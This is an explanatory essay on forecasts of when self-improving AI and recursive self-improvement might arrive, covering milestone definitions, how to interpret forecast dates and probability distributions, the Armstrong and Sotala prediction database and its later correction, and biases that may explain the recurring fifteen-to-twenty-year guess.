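# Forecasts of when self-improving AI will arrive, and how far to trust them

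## What is being forecast when someone says self-improving AI is years away?

Self-improving AI is AI that helps design and build better AI. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and a common guess is that it is fifteen to twenty years away. As of 2026, published forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond. They differ partly because people disagree about how fast the technology is moving, but much of the spread comes from people using the same name for different events or meaning different things when they name a year.

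### Good's argument

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the core idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wanted this to happen, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

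The conclusion also needs a premise that the steps leave out. A better designer can make a better machine, but the next improvement may be smaller than the last. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (reprinted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If it is false, machines could keep improving themselves without causing an explosion. For example, if the first machine builds a successor 10% better than itself, that successor builds one 5% better, the next builds one 2.5% better, and so on, the improvements never stop but their total never exceeds about 21%.

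Good also assumed that the process would start with a machine that outperforms everyone at every intellectual task. Most forecasters today start it with an AI that is good at AI research, regardless of its other abilities. This narrower requirement brings the start closer and splits Good's single event into several.

### From research tool to intelligence explosion

The least demanding reading of "self-improving AI" is AI used as a research tool. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. On that reading, self-improving AI is already here, since AI companies have their models write code, filter training data and grade the output of other models. Some observers see this as the early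 stages of Good's loop, while others think it is about as important as the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a more demanding milestone that it calls the automated coder. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) described a system able to replace a company's entire coding staff. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead described the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The later test is easier to pass, because a company could prefer its AI to its engineers while the engineers were still doing useful work.

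Coding is only part of AI research, though. Toner and colleagues arrange the work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then having ideas, then strategy and leadership. If AI speeds up only the lower rungs, the remaining work limits how much faster the whole project can go, a rule known in computer science as Amdahl's law. If coding takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its original time, so it is about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. The 60% is invented for the example, but some ceiling of this kind exists for as long as people do the rest of the work at their old pace.

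Automation of AI research means that AI does the rest too, including choosing the ideas. This takes what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The group's milestone for this is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that can take over AI research as a whole. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A stricter definition from the group's 2025 model, quoted by Cunningham, requires the AI to do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents.

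*When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Other people use the term much more loosely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the version without humans "maximalist" and also describes a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI companies compounds. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" version, in which a system rebuilds its own design while keeping its memories and goals. A forecast of recursive self-improvement is therefore close to meaningless unless the forecaster specifies how much human help they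 assume.

An AI that can build its successor unaided could arrive before the SAR. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, proposed three thresholds in April 2026, which Cunningham also collects. At adequacy, AI can just barely keep a field going with no people in it. At parity, removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would raise output. An AI that could build its successor only slowly and badly would meet Anthropic's definition at adequacy, but its owners would still have good reason to keep their researchers.

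An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates, so that capability rises very fast. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked AI researchers to judge the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Full automation of research does not guarantee such an explosion. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the step from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the acceleration dies down until more computing power arrives.

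The group defines three milestones beyond SAR. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is better than the best human researcher at an AI company by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

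Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest. Two people could therefore watch the same events and disagree about when it began.

### Why one date cannot stand in for another

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about different milestones. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". It defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Researchers date the two milestones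 decades apart, even though they sound almost alike.

Neither definition singles out AI research. A SAR might be useless at nursing or bricklaying, so its arrival would not mean that HLMI had arrived. But "every task" includes the tasks of AI researchers, so anyone who expects HLMI by some year should expect machines capable of AI research by that year at the latest. The HLMI date doesn't show how much sooner those machines could arrive. Because the question concerns feasibility, HLMI could arrive while most people still have jobs.

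One of the main things forecasters disagree about is how wide the gap would be. Toner and colleagues found that some participants thought it self-evident that an AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected a lag because AI systems may need large amounts of data from each new field before they perform well in it. They also pointed out that in many fields even the best experts cannot reason their way to an answer and have to run one experiment to learn what the next should be. Someone who holds the first view can treat a SAR date and an HLMI date as nearly the same, but for someone who expects a lag that would be a serious mistake.

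A person's reputation for early or late dates also does not carry over from one milestone to the next. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *q1 2026 timelines update* expected the automated coder sooner than Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, but expected TED-AI later than Lifland did.

Forecasts of when "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) will arrive are not worth much, because informed people cannot agree whether it already has. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, a model already on sale, basically met that definition. Cotra was among those who disagreed, and she called for clearer milestones in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

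### What a year can mean

Even when people agree on the event, a forecast can take several forms. The simplest is a year with no probability attached. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". A forecast's lead time is the number of years between when it is made and the date it names, so Vinge's was thirty years. The date and lead time can change independently. Someone who predicted 2028 in 2010 and predicts 2044 in 2026 has moved the date by 16 years, but the lead time is still 18 years.

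Someone who gives a single year might mean the year they think likeliest, the year by which they think the odds reach even, or the year by which they would be astonished if nothing had happened. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) complains that several newspapers confused these meanings. The year in the title *AI 2027* was a mode, meaning the single likeliest year. When the scenario came out, the median date for AGI was 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, and 2031 for Lifland. Press reports treated 2027 as a confident prediction and then compared it with newer medians, which made the forecasters' change of mind look bigger than it was.

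The most likely year and the median differ because these forecasts are lopsided. The event cannot happen earlier than today, but it could be delayed for a very long time. In December 2025, for example, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, though he has since revised this forecast. The gap between his median and the 90% point was more than fifty years, compared with five years between the 10% point and the median.

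A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. Someone with a median of 2040 thinks there is also a 50% chance it will happen later or never, and may give the year 2040 itself only a 3% or 4% chance. Arrival in 2034 or 2050 would therefore not prove them wrong.

A full probability distribution removes most of the ambiguity, and three points are enough for a rough one. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asked the other half for the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's three answers. The form of the question affects the answers.

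Many forecasts are also conditional. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, who are calling for a slowdown, wrote that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. The overall probability of an event can differ from the conditional one. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. A forecast that assumes no slowdown also can't be scored as right or wrong if one comes.

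### Two people who both say 2040

Suppose that in 2026 Anna and Ben both give 2040 as their median date for the automation of AI research, but Anna puts the chance of it happening by the end of 2030 at 10% and Ben puts it at 35%. Their forecasts would look identical in a headline that gave only the median date.

Anna and Ben should not make the same plans. Suppose each runs a public agency and can fund either a thorough safety programme that delivers at the end of 2030 or a cruder one that is ready in 2028. Under Anna's forecast, the thorough programme has a one-in-ten chance of arriving too late, which she might well accept for the sake of quality. Under Ben's, the chance is more than one in three, so he should probably fund the cruder programme first. A commenter on the forum post *broad timelines* goes further, arguing that most people should concentrate on the early part of their distribution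 even when it is wide, because early arrival would be riskier and work aimed at it is easier to target, since less will have changed by then. People who follow that advice risk having no plan if the early date passes. Mowshowitz makes both points about 2027, calling a plan bad if it needs more time than that or if it would collapse should the crucial events come later.

If self-improving AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, Anna's chance of arrival by 2040 falls from 50% to 44%, because she had 40 points of probability on the years 2031 to 2040, out of the 90 she has left. Ben had only 15 points on those years, out of a remaining 65, so his chance falls to 23%. If both expect probability to keep building up after 2040 at the same yearly rate as in the 2030s, Anna's median moves to about 2041. Ben's moves to about 2052, even though he was more worried than Anna about the near term.

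The difference comes from what Ben and Anna expected. To put 35% on a few years and only 15% on the following decade, Ben must have thought that current methods would either produce self-improving AI soon or run into a problem that takes a long time to fix. If it hasn't arrived by 2030, the first possibility becomes less likely. Anna expected gradual progress, so she has seen roughly what she expected. However, the arithmetic assumes that they have learned only that self-improving AI hasn't arrived. If by 2030 AI were doing nine-tenths of the research and taking over more of the rest, neither should push the date back in this mechanical way.

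If the event does not happen by 2030, an onlooker who initially trusted Anna and Ben equally would learn little about which of them forecasts better. Anna gave that outcome 90% and Ben gave it 65%, so the onlooker's confidence in Anna should rise only from 50% to 58%. If the event does happen by 2030, confidence in Ben should rise to 78%.

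## How common is the fifteen-to-twenty-year guess?

The main evidence that people keep placing AI about twenty years away comes from one collection of predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that about a third of dated predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years in the future, the most common range. They also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but that result came from a misread spreadsheet column. The finding about the 15-to-25-year range has held up better, though it is weaker than the popular saying that AI is always twenty years away.

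### How the database was made

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned the collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950, and the team kept 257. They defined "prediction" broadly enough to include the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 gave or implied a date for human-level AI, and all the results about lead times come from those 95.

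People who thought AI was impossible gave no date, so they are missing from the 95 predictions. Armstrong noted in his first write-up, the blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), that this view was common in the early days of computing. The early entries therefore make it look as though people of that time expected AI sooner than they did.

Few of the 95 predictions could be entered in a spreadsheet as stated, so Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each to a single year. If an author gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year, and if an author gave a range, he used the midpoint. For a survey, he entered the median expert's answer as one prediction. Some authors had predicted something short of human-level AI, such as a child-like AI, and others had predicted superintelligence. He left their dates unchanged because both groups were small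 and roughly equal in size.

The midpoint rule can create short lead times. "Within thirty years" could be read as a deadline, which gives a lead time of 30 years, or as a range starting today, whose midpoint is 15 years away. Armstrong settled such cases by reading extracts from the source. AI Impacts, which re-analysed the data in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* (2015), objected that his method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the two phrases probably mean much the same.

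### Fifteen to 25 years away

To test whether people always predict that AI is 15 to 25 years away, Armstrong and Sotala grouped predictions by how many years ahead they placed its arrival. Of the 62 predictions they believed came from experts, 21 (34%) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). That is 34 of all 95 predictions, or 36%. Excluding the 12 predictions that placed it more than 75 years ahead raises the share to about 40%.

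If the remaining 83 predictions had been spread evenly over 75 years, a ten-year band would have held about 11 of them, but this one held 34. Some unevenness is to be expected, but a peak three times as high as the even level is hard to dismiss. Still, nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the band, and the band is twice as wide as the popular range of fifteen to twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figures only "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range.

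They put more weight on how much the predictors disagreed. Gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common, and seven of the 95 named dates after 2100. In a conference talk also called *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) urged his audience to widen their uncertainty in both directions and gave his own 80% range as roughly 5 to 100 years. The database includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he explained that he had counted this as a non-expert prediction and no longer stood by it.

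### Just before the predictor dies

The other popular claim is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named it the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. His essay *The Maes-Garreau Point* gave a loose version, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime, and he admitted that he had not checked many predictions. Maes had looked at people who publicly predicted that human minds would be copied into computers. She reportedly found that each person's predicted date was the year they would turn seventy, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that nobody kept her data.

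Armstrong and Sotala tested a strict version of the law. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the predictor would die, and they compared that year with the year the predictor expected AI to arrive. If the law held, most of the differences would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero.

The predictions didn't fit Kelly's looser version either. In the discussion under Armstrong's blog post, Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and counted how many predictors expected AI before they died. He kept only the earliest prediction from anyone who had made several, which left 46. Of these, 19 fell within the predictor's lifetime and 27 fell after it.

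AI Impacts later also checked the law by comparing predictors' ages with their lead times. If everyone expected to die at 80 and predicted that AI would arrive that year, a 30-year-old would give a lead time of 50 years and a 60-year-old a lead time of 20, so the correlation would be −1. In the data it was −0.017, which is close to zero. These checks all count against the law for human-level AI, but it might still hold for copying minds into computers, since that would save a person from death more directly.

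### The misread column

Katja Grace of AI Impacts discovered the mistake in the claim about experts when she noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she traced it to a column recording how each person had reached their prediction. One of the column's eight options was "expert authority", and 62 predictions had that label, the same as the supposed number of experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

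The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them, so an expert who argued from a model or a trend counted as a "non-expert". Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on general AI, were in that group, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Five people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because the database held more than one of their predictions. The original comparison therefore can't show whether experts and non-experts predict alike.

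In an edited version of the database, AI Impacts had already sorted the predictors by the work they did. It separated people working specifically on AGI from other AI researchers and put everyone else under "futurists" or "others". Armstrong used these groups to rework his lead-time figures for Grace's correction. The table combines his shares with AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

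| Group | Lead time of 10–25 years | Lead time over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Number of predictors since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 | 6 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 | 6 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 | 41 |

Futurists and researchers trying to build AGI were the most inclined to predict AI in "about twenty years". Armstrong saw a clear tendency to predict AI 10 to 25 years out in every group except "others", but it is mild among AI researchers outside AGI. About 77% of these researchers named a date within 75 years. If those dates had been spread evenly, about 15% of the group would have fallen in the 10-to-25-year range, compared with the actual 27%. Their median date was 2051, around forty years or more away for predictions made between 2000 and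 2012.

The overall pattern is also weaker in the reworked figures. In the original analysis, 36% of predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. In the reworked one, the same share fell in a wider band that starts at 10 years. Part of the change arises because AI Impacts recorded the earliest year in which a person had implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, so "AI by 2060" became 2060 even if the speaker would have said the same of 2045. This method can make predictions look too late, while Armstrong's midpoints can make them look too early. The median date was 2030 by Armstrong's method and 2037 by AI Impacts'.

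These groups are too small for fine comparisons. Armstrong's percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% for "others" a single prediction. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, called the sorting "quick and imprecise" and suspected that her colleague had labelled people futurists partly because they sounded confident about futuristic technology. She trusted the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers more, since about 85% of the AGI researchers named earlier dates than the median for the others. That gap might reflect inside knowledge, but people who think AGI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it. A difference between groups doesn't show which one forecasts better.

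### Has the lead time stayed the same?

The saying that AI is always twenty years away implies that the predicted date keeps moving later as time passes. Armstrong and Sotala looked for evidence of this in 15 predictions whose dates had passed. They found that these failed predictions had lead times similar to those in the whole collection, and concluded that newer predictions might well suffer from the same biases.

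The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine dates have passed: all three from 1980, two from 1990 and one from 2000. Three of those six predictions had a lead time of 10 years, two had 20 and one had 30, even though people's habits never changed. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter lead times than the full set. If their lead times look like those of the full set, that suggests habits did change. But the resemblance isn't strong evidence of anything, because there are only 15 failures.

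The popular claim gets more support from comparing old and new predictions. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar lead times. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two groups, which could easily be chance. The median predicted date moved from 2024 in the earlier group to 2042 in the later one, which roughly fits the claim. But the median lead time in AI Impacts' version of the data was 30 years, longer than the claimed fifteen to twenty.

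Only six entries date from before 1980, so the comparison is weak evidence about those decades. All six had lead times below the median of 30 years. If they came from the same distribution as the rest, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would be 1.6%. The earliest public predictors therefore seem to have been more optimistic than later ones, which doesn't fit a constant guess. Because these six people chose to publish, their forecasts are also a poor guide to what their colleagues thought.

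Most of the predictions date from the decade or two before the paper, so the cluster could come from people naming the same date in different years. Someone who predicted 2030 in both 2005 and 2012 would have given lead times of 25 and 18 years, and both would count towards the cluster. A commenter in a forum discussion of *How We're Predicting AI* suggested that experts might have been converging on a date while the subject was attracting a burst of attention. Another participant replied that predictors rarely cited one another. The first answered that people can share ideas without citing them, and that the way to find out was to see whether experts still clustered around 2040 once the 2020s and 2030s arrived.

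### One database, many kinds of prediction

AI Impacts added some predictions that the original team had missed, but still cut the total from 95 to 65. It removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, data whose collection seemed biased, and entries that were not about general AI. It also removed survey results. Under the original rules, a survey of 63 people by the AI researcher Donald Michie would have counted for no more than one journalist's guess. Because there were so few early entries, that choice could change the results for a whole period.

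Removing the surveys left only predictions from people who had chosen to make them public. AI Impacts compared these predictions with surveys of similar groups and found that about half the surveys gave later dates, with a typical difference of around a decade. People with startling views have more reason to publish them, so the database probably makes short lead times look more common than they are among researchers generally.

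The remaining predictions still concern different events. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found that some people used "human-level AI" to mean an almost perfect copy of a human, while others meant software that could undercut a human at work. Only some required it to be as cheap as a person. An audience member at Armstrong's 2012 talk asked whether he had separated these definitions. Armstrong said he had not, because he had so little data that splitting it would have let him say even less.

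In the database, lead times of roughly 10 to 25 years were unusually common among people who publicly named a date for human-level AI, most of them in the two decades or so before 2012. The pattern remains after the correction, mainly among AGI researchers and futurists. But neither the original study nor the re-analysis covered forecasts of when AI would begin to improve itself, so the database can't show that people tend to place recursive self-improvement, with or without human help, fifteen to twenty years away.

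### Predictions since 2012

No later study appears to have repeated the test on predictions from the 2020s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still relies on Armstrong and Sotala for evidence of what it calls "moving horizon" bias and warns that their finding comes from a limited dataset.

Much larger collections exist, but their size is misleading. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) repeats an AI Impacts estimate of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including survey responses. In *AGI/Singularity*, a web page that the technology research firm AIMultiple updated in February 2026, Dilmegani claims to analyse 9,800 predictions from researchers, entrepreneurs and online forecasting communities. A large survey can supply thousands of predictions from the same year in answer to the same question, and these reveal little about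 whether lead times stay constant from one decade to the next.

Smaller lists have different problems. *Timeline of AI timelines* records the year each prediction was made and the year it names, which a new test would need. But some of its entries are dates by which experts surveyed in 2017 saw a 90% chance of HLMI, such as 2109 and 2118. Mixing those with median dates would make the lead times meaningless. The blogger jessicata hand-picked the predictions in *2025 in AI predictions*, so the list is useful for checking individual claims but can't show how common any lead time is.

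The available summary figures suggest that forecasts no longer cluster together. Dilmegani reports that AI researchers in recent surveys predict the 2040s, forecasting communities around the 2030s, and entrepreneurs a few years from now. Counting from 2026, only the researchers' estimate is still roughly fifteen to twenty years.

Researchers' median date moved later in the second half of the 2010s and then returned to the 2040s, rather than being pushed back each year. When Grace reviewed the surveys in 2015, the recent ones mostly gave dates between 2040 and 2050, which were then 25 to 35 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers with a median of about 2060, or about 41 years away. A 2023 survey had a median of 2047, which was 24 years away. The surveys used different questions and respondents, so the size of this fall in lead time is unreliable,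 but if researchers had always said "twenty years", the medians would have been 2039 and then 2043.

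## Why does the same number keep coming back?

People who predict AI in about twenty years may choose that date because it suits them, or they may be guessing and think twenty years sounds sensible. People who expect a much longer wait may also keep quiet, which would make twenty-year forecasts look more common than they are. Or twenty years may be a reasonable forecast. Of these explanations, the silence of people who expect a longer wait has the most evidence and self-interest has the least. A careful forecaster can predict the same wait year after year without making a mistake, but after seventy years without success, history alone can hardly justify a wait as short as twenty years.

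### A date that suits the forecaster

Armstrong and Sotala describe the usual suspicion that placing AI 15 to 25 years away suits the person making the prediction, who gets credit for working on something that will matter and can't be proved wrong during their current career. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point in his book *Superintelligence*, where he calls twenty years the "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change.

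It isn't obvious that twenty years is the most rewarding choice, though. In the discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace's forum post introducing Bostrom's chapter on forecasting, one participant warned that it is easy to invent an incentive to explain whatever dates people give. Another compared AI forecasters with economists at banks, who also want to make an impression. For these economists a long-term forecast means about five years, and the participant had never seen one longer than ten. Mistakes do them little harm because they can advertise the predictions that came true, so they benefit from making many short-range ones.

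A forecaster can keep predicting that something is the same number of years away, even in public. According to a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Elon Musk said in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that full self-driving was about a year away. The commenter suspects that technology executives forecast AI breakthroughs the same way. If that is right, the incentive can keep a forecast one year away as easily as twenty.

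AI Impacts found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and their lead times. This counts against the Maes–Garreau law, and also against the idea that forecasters want dates that fall after their careers end. If they did, older forecasters could choose shorter lead times, since a 60-year-old would need perhaps ten years and a 35-year-old thirty.

Surveys are another check, because respondents are usually anonymous and gain no credit for an exciting answer. In the surveys that AI Impacts had collected by the mid-2010s, the median forecast was still commonly twenty to forty years away. Self-interest therefore can't be the main reason people put AI a few decades away, though it may help explain why public statements tend to give earlier dates. It can also encourage caution. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson observed that his colleagues remembered the field's failed predictions and tried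 to stay respectable, for instance by focusing on more modest kinds of AI.

### Who speaks up

Public predictions about AI come from people who had a reason to make one. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts explains why those people tend to expect AI soon. Besides wanting to say something startling, people who expect AI in ten years have more reason to warn others than people who expect it in a hundred. Publishers also probably prefer the more alarming book.

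People who collect forecasts can add to the bias. Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The compilers of the original database entered Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

Later dates can be missing from the record even when the collector makes no error. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the rest won't, so only the earlier dates enter the record. This could also keep the lead time constant. If authors in 2000 write about 2025 and authors in 2025 write about 2050, the recorded lead times will be under 25 years for both groups, even if most of them expect AI much later.

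Optimists are more likely to go into AI research, which biases the pool of expert forecasters. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups' forecasts as rough upper limits on this bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and people outside the field. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those were aimed specifically at AGI researchers.

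Grace reported in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* that when AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave forecasts 0 to 23 years later. The underlying table has one small exception, a set of interviews in which AGI researchers gave a median two years earlier than the matching statements, while other AI researchers gave a median 11 years later. The 23-year gap comes from a survey of people at conferences on converging technologies, and AI Impacts had very few public statements from similar people to compare it with.

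AI Impacts calls the analysis rough, and it gives the typical gap as a decade in one place and less than a decade in another. The method may also understate the gap, because survey respondents often gave the year when they thought the chance would reach 50%, while AI Impacts' way of reading public statements can make the predictions in them look too late.

The contrast was sharper in the 1970s. The six public predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but the median answer in Michie's survey of British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s was fifty years. That median is imprecise because respondents apparently had no option between twenty and fifty years. Still, almost all of them expected to wait more than twenty years, so the public optimists were evidently not typical of their colleagues.

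Selection therefore explains part of the pattern. If it makes public predictions about a decade too early, and those predictions typically give a date twenty years away, then similar people who didn't volunteer a date would typically expect it to take about thirty years.

### Guessing without feedback

People who forecast when human-level AI will arrive do so under poor conditions for good judgment. Drawing on research by several psychologists, Armstrong and Sotala say that experts do well when they face similar cases repeatedly, find out quickly whether they were right, and can break the problem into parts or check it by objective analysis. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone predicting the first human-level AI has a single case to judge and may wait decades for the answer. The only condition clearly in the AI forecaster's favour is that people expect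 some errors.

Grace cautions that the list doesn't show how much harder AI is to predict than other things. It also doesn't explain why many forecasts cluster. Forecasters who get no feedback should disagree widely, and they do, but many of them wouldn't come close to the same number without some shared influence.

That influence might be anchoring, in which people start from a number they have already heard and adjust it too little. Luke Muehlhauser raised this possibility in a 2016 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had published well-known estimates of when computers would match the processing power of the brain. In 2009, Moravec expected a machine of that power to cost $1,000 within 20 to 30 years. Muehlhauser had the impression that such estimates may have strongly influenced the dates experts gave over the previous fifteen years or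 so. If he is right, experts whose dates match the hardware forecasts are partly repeating them.

Muehlhauser also suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive place it 10 to 50 years away by default. Less than ten years feels too soon to them when nobody can see a clear path to the technology, and more than fifty feels overconfident unless they have a specific obstacle in mind. This would explain why so many forecasts fall within a few decades, but not why they cluster near twenty years.

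Muehlhauser's conversations with forecasters fit the idea that the number comes before the reasons. He sometimes changed a person's mind about part of their argument, such as how much weight to give past failures, but they rarely changed their date. He concluded that the reasons they discussed may never have produced the date, and thought the same might be true of his own forecasts.

People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Armstrong and Sotala note that project managers often estimate a project's length quite well when they aren't directly involved in it. AGI researchers are directly involved, so the planning fallacy may be one reason they name earlier dates than other AI researchers. AI Impacts mentions it as a possible cause, along with wishful thinking, but hasn't separated the effects of either from those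 of real expertise.

Even a detached observer has to know what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning hard work and money, from insight. People can estimate grind from experience. Video game studios, for example, are often too optimistic about release dates but are rarely wildly wrong. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. A 2013 article from MIRI retells a story in which the mathematician David Hilbert, in the early 1920s, told an audience that probably all of them would see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof that a certain number was transcendental. The transcendence proof came a few years later and the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was still unproven when the article appeared. Anyone who forecasts AI by extending a trend in computing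 power assumes that the remaining work is grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many such forecasters never argue for that assumption.

Poor judgement can also make forecasts too late. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would defeat the human world champion. Of the 43 whose answers the article reports, one chose the correct year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, while 29 guessed too late or said it would never happen. Their field had made regular progress for two decades, and extending the trend gave almost exactly the right answer. So we can't assume that a general human tendency to underestimate delays affects every forecast about AI.

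Muehlhauser proposed a way to check whether "a few decades" is just what people say when they don't know. Researchers could collect old long-range forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers, and see how far away each was predicted to be. If those forecasts also cluster around a few decades, the number probably comes from how people guess about any technology.

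### When a constant lead time is reasonable

Critics sometimes treat a familiar lead time as itself a sign of bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, invoked "Platt's Law", the quip that AI is always thirty years away, against Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which was based on estimates of the brain's computing power. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that this does little to undermine her report. A sound method can produce a familiar number, and as AI Impacts points out, some reasonable forecasts give the same lead time even when they are made later.

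The simplest example is a constant hazard, the assumption that an event which has not yet happened has the same chance of happening in every year. Suppose the hazard is 4% a year. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after *t* years is about e^(−0.04*t*), and the median lead time is the value of *t* that makes this one half:

*t* = ln 2 / 0.04 = 0.693 / 0.04 ≈ 17 years

A forecaster who believes this in 2026 gives a median date of 2043. If self-improving AI has not arrived by 2036, the same forecaster gives 2053. Someone who reads only the dates would think the forecast had slipped by ten years, but the forecaster still believes the same thing.

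The formula explains why the lead time stays the same, but the figure of 17 years comes entirely from the choice of a 4% hazard. A hazard of 2% gives a median lead time of 35 years, and 1% gives 69. A median of fifteen to twenty years requires a hazard between about 3.5% and 4.6%.

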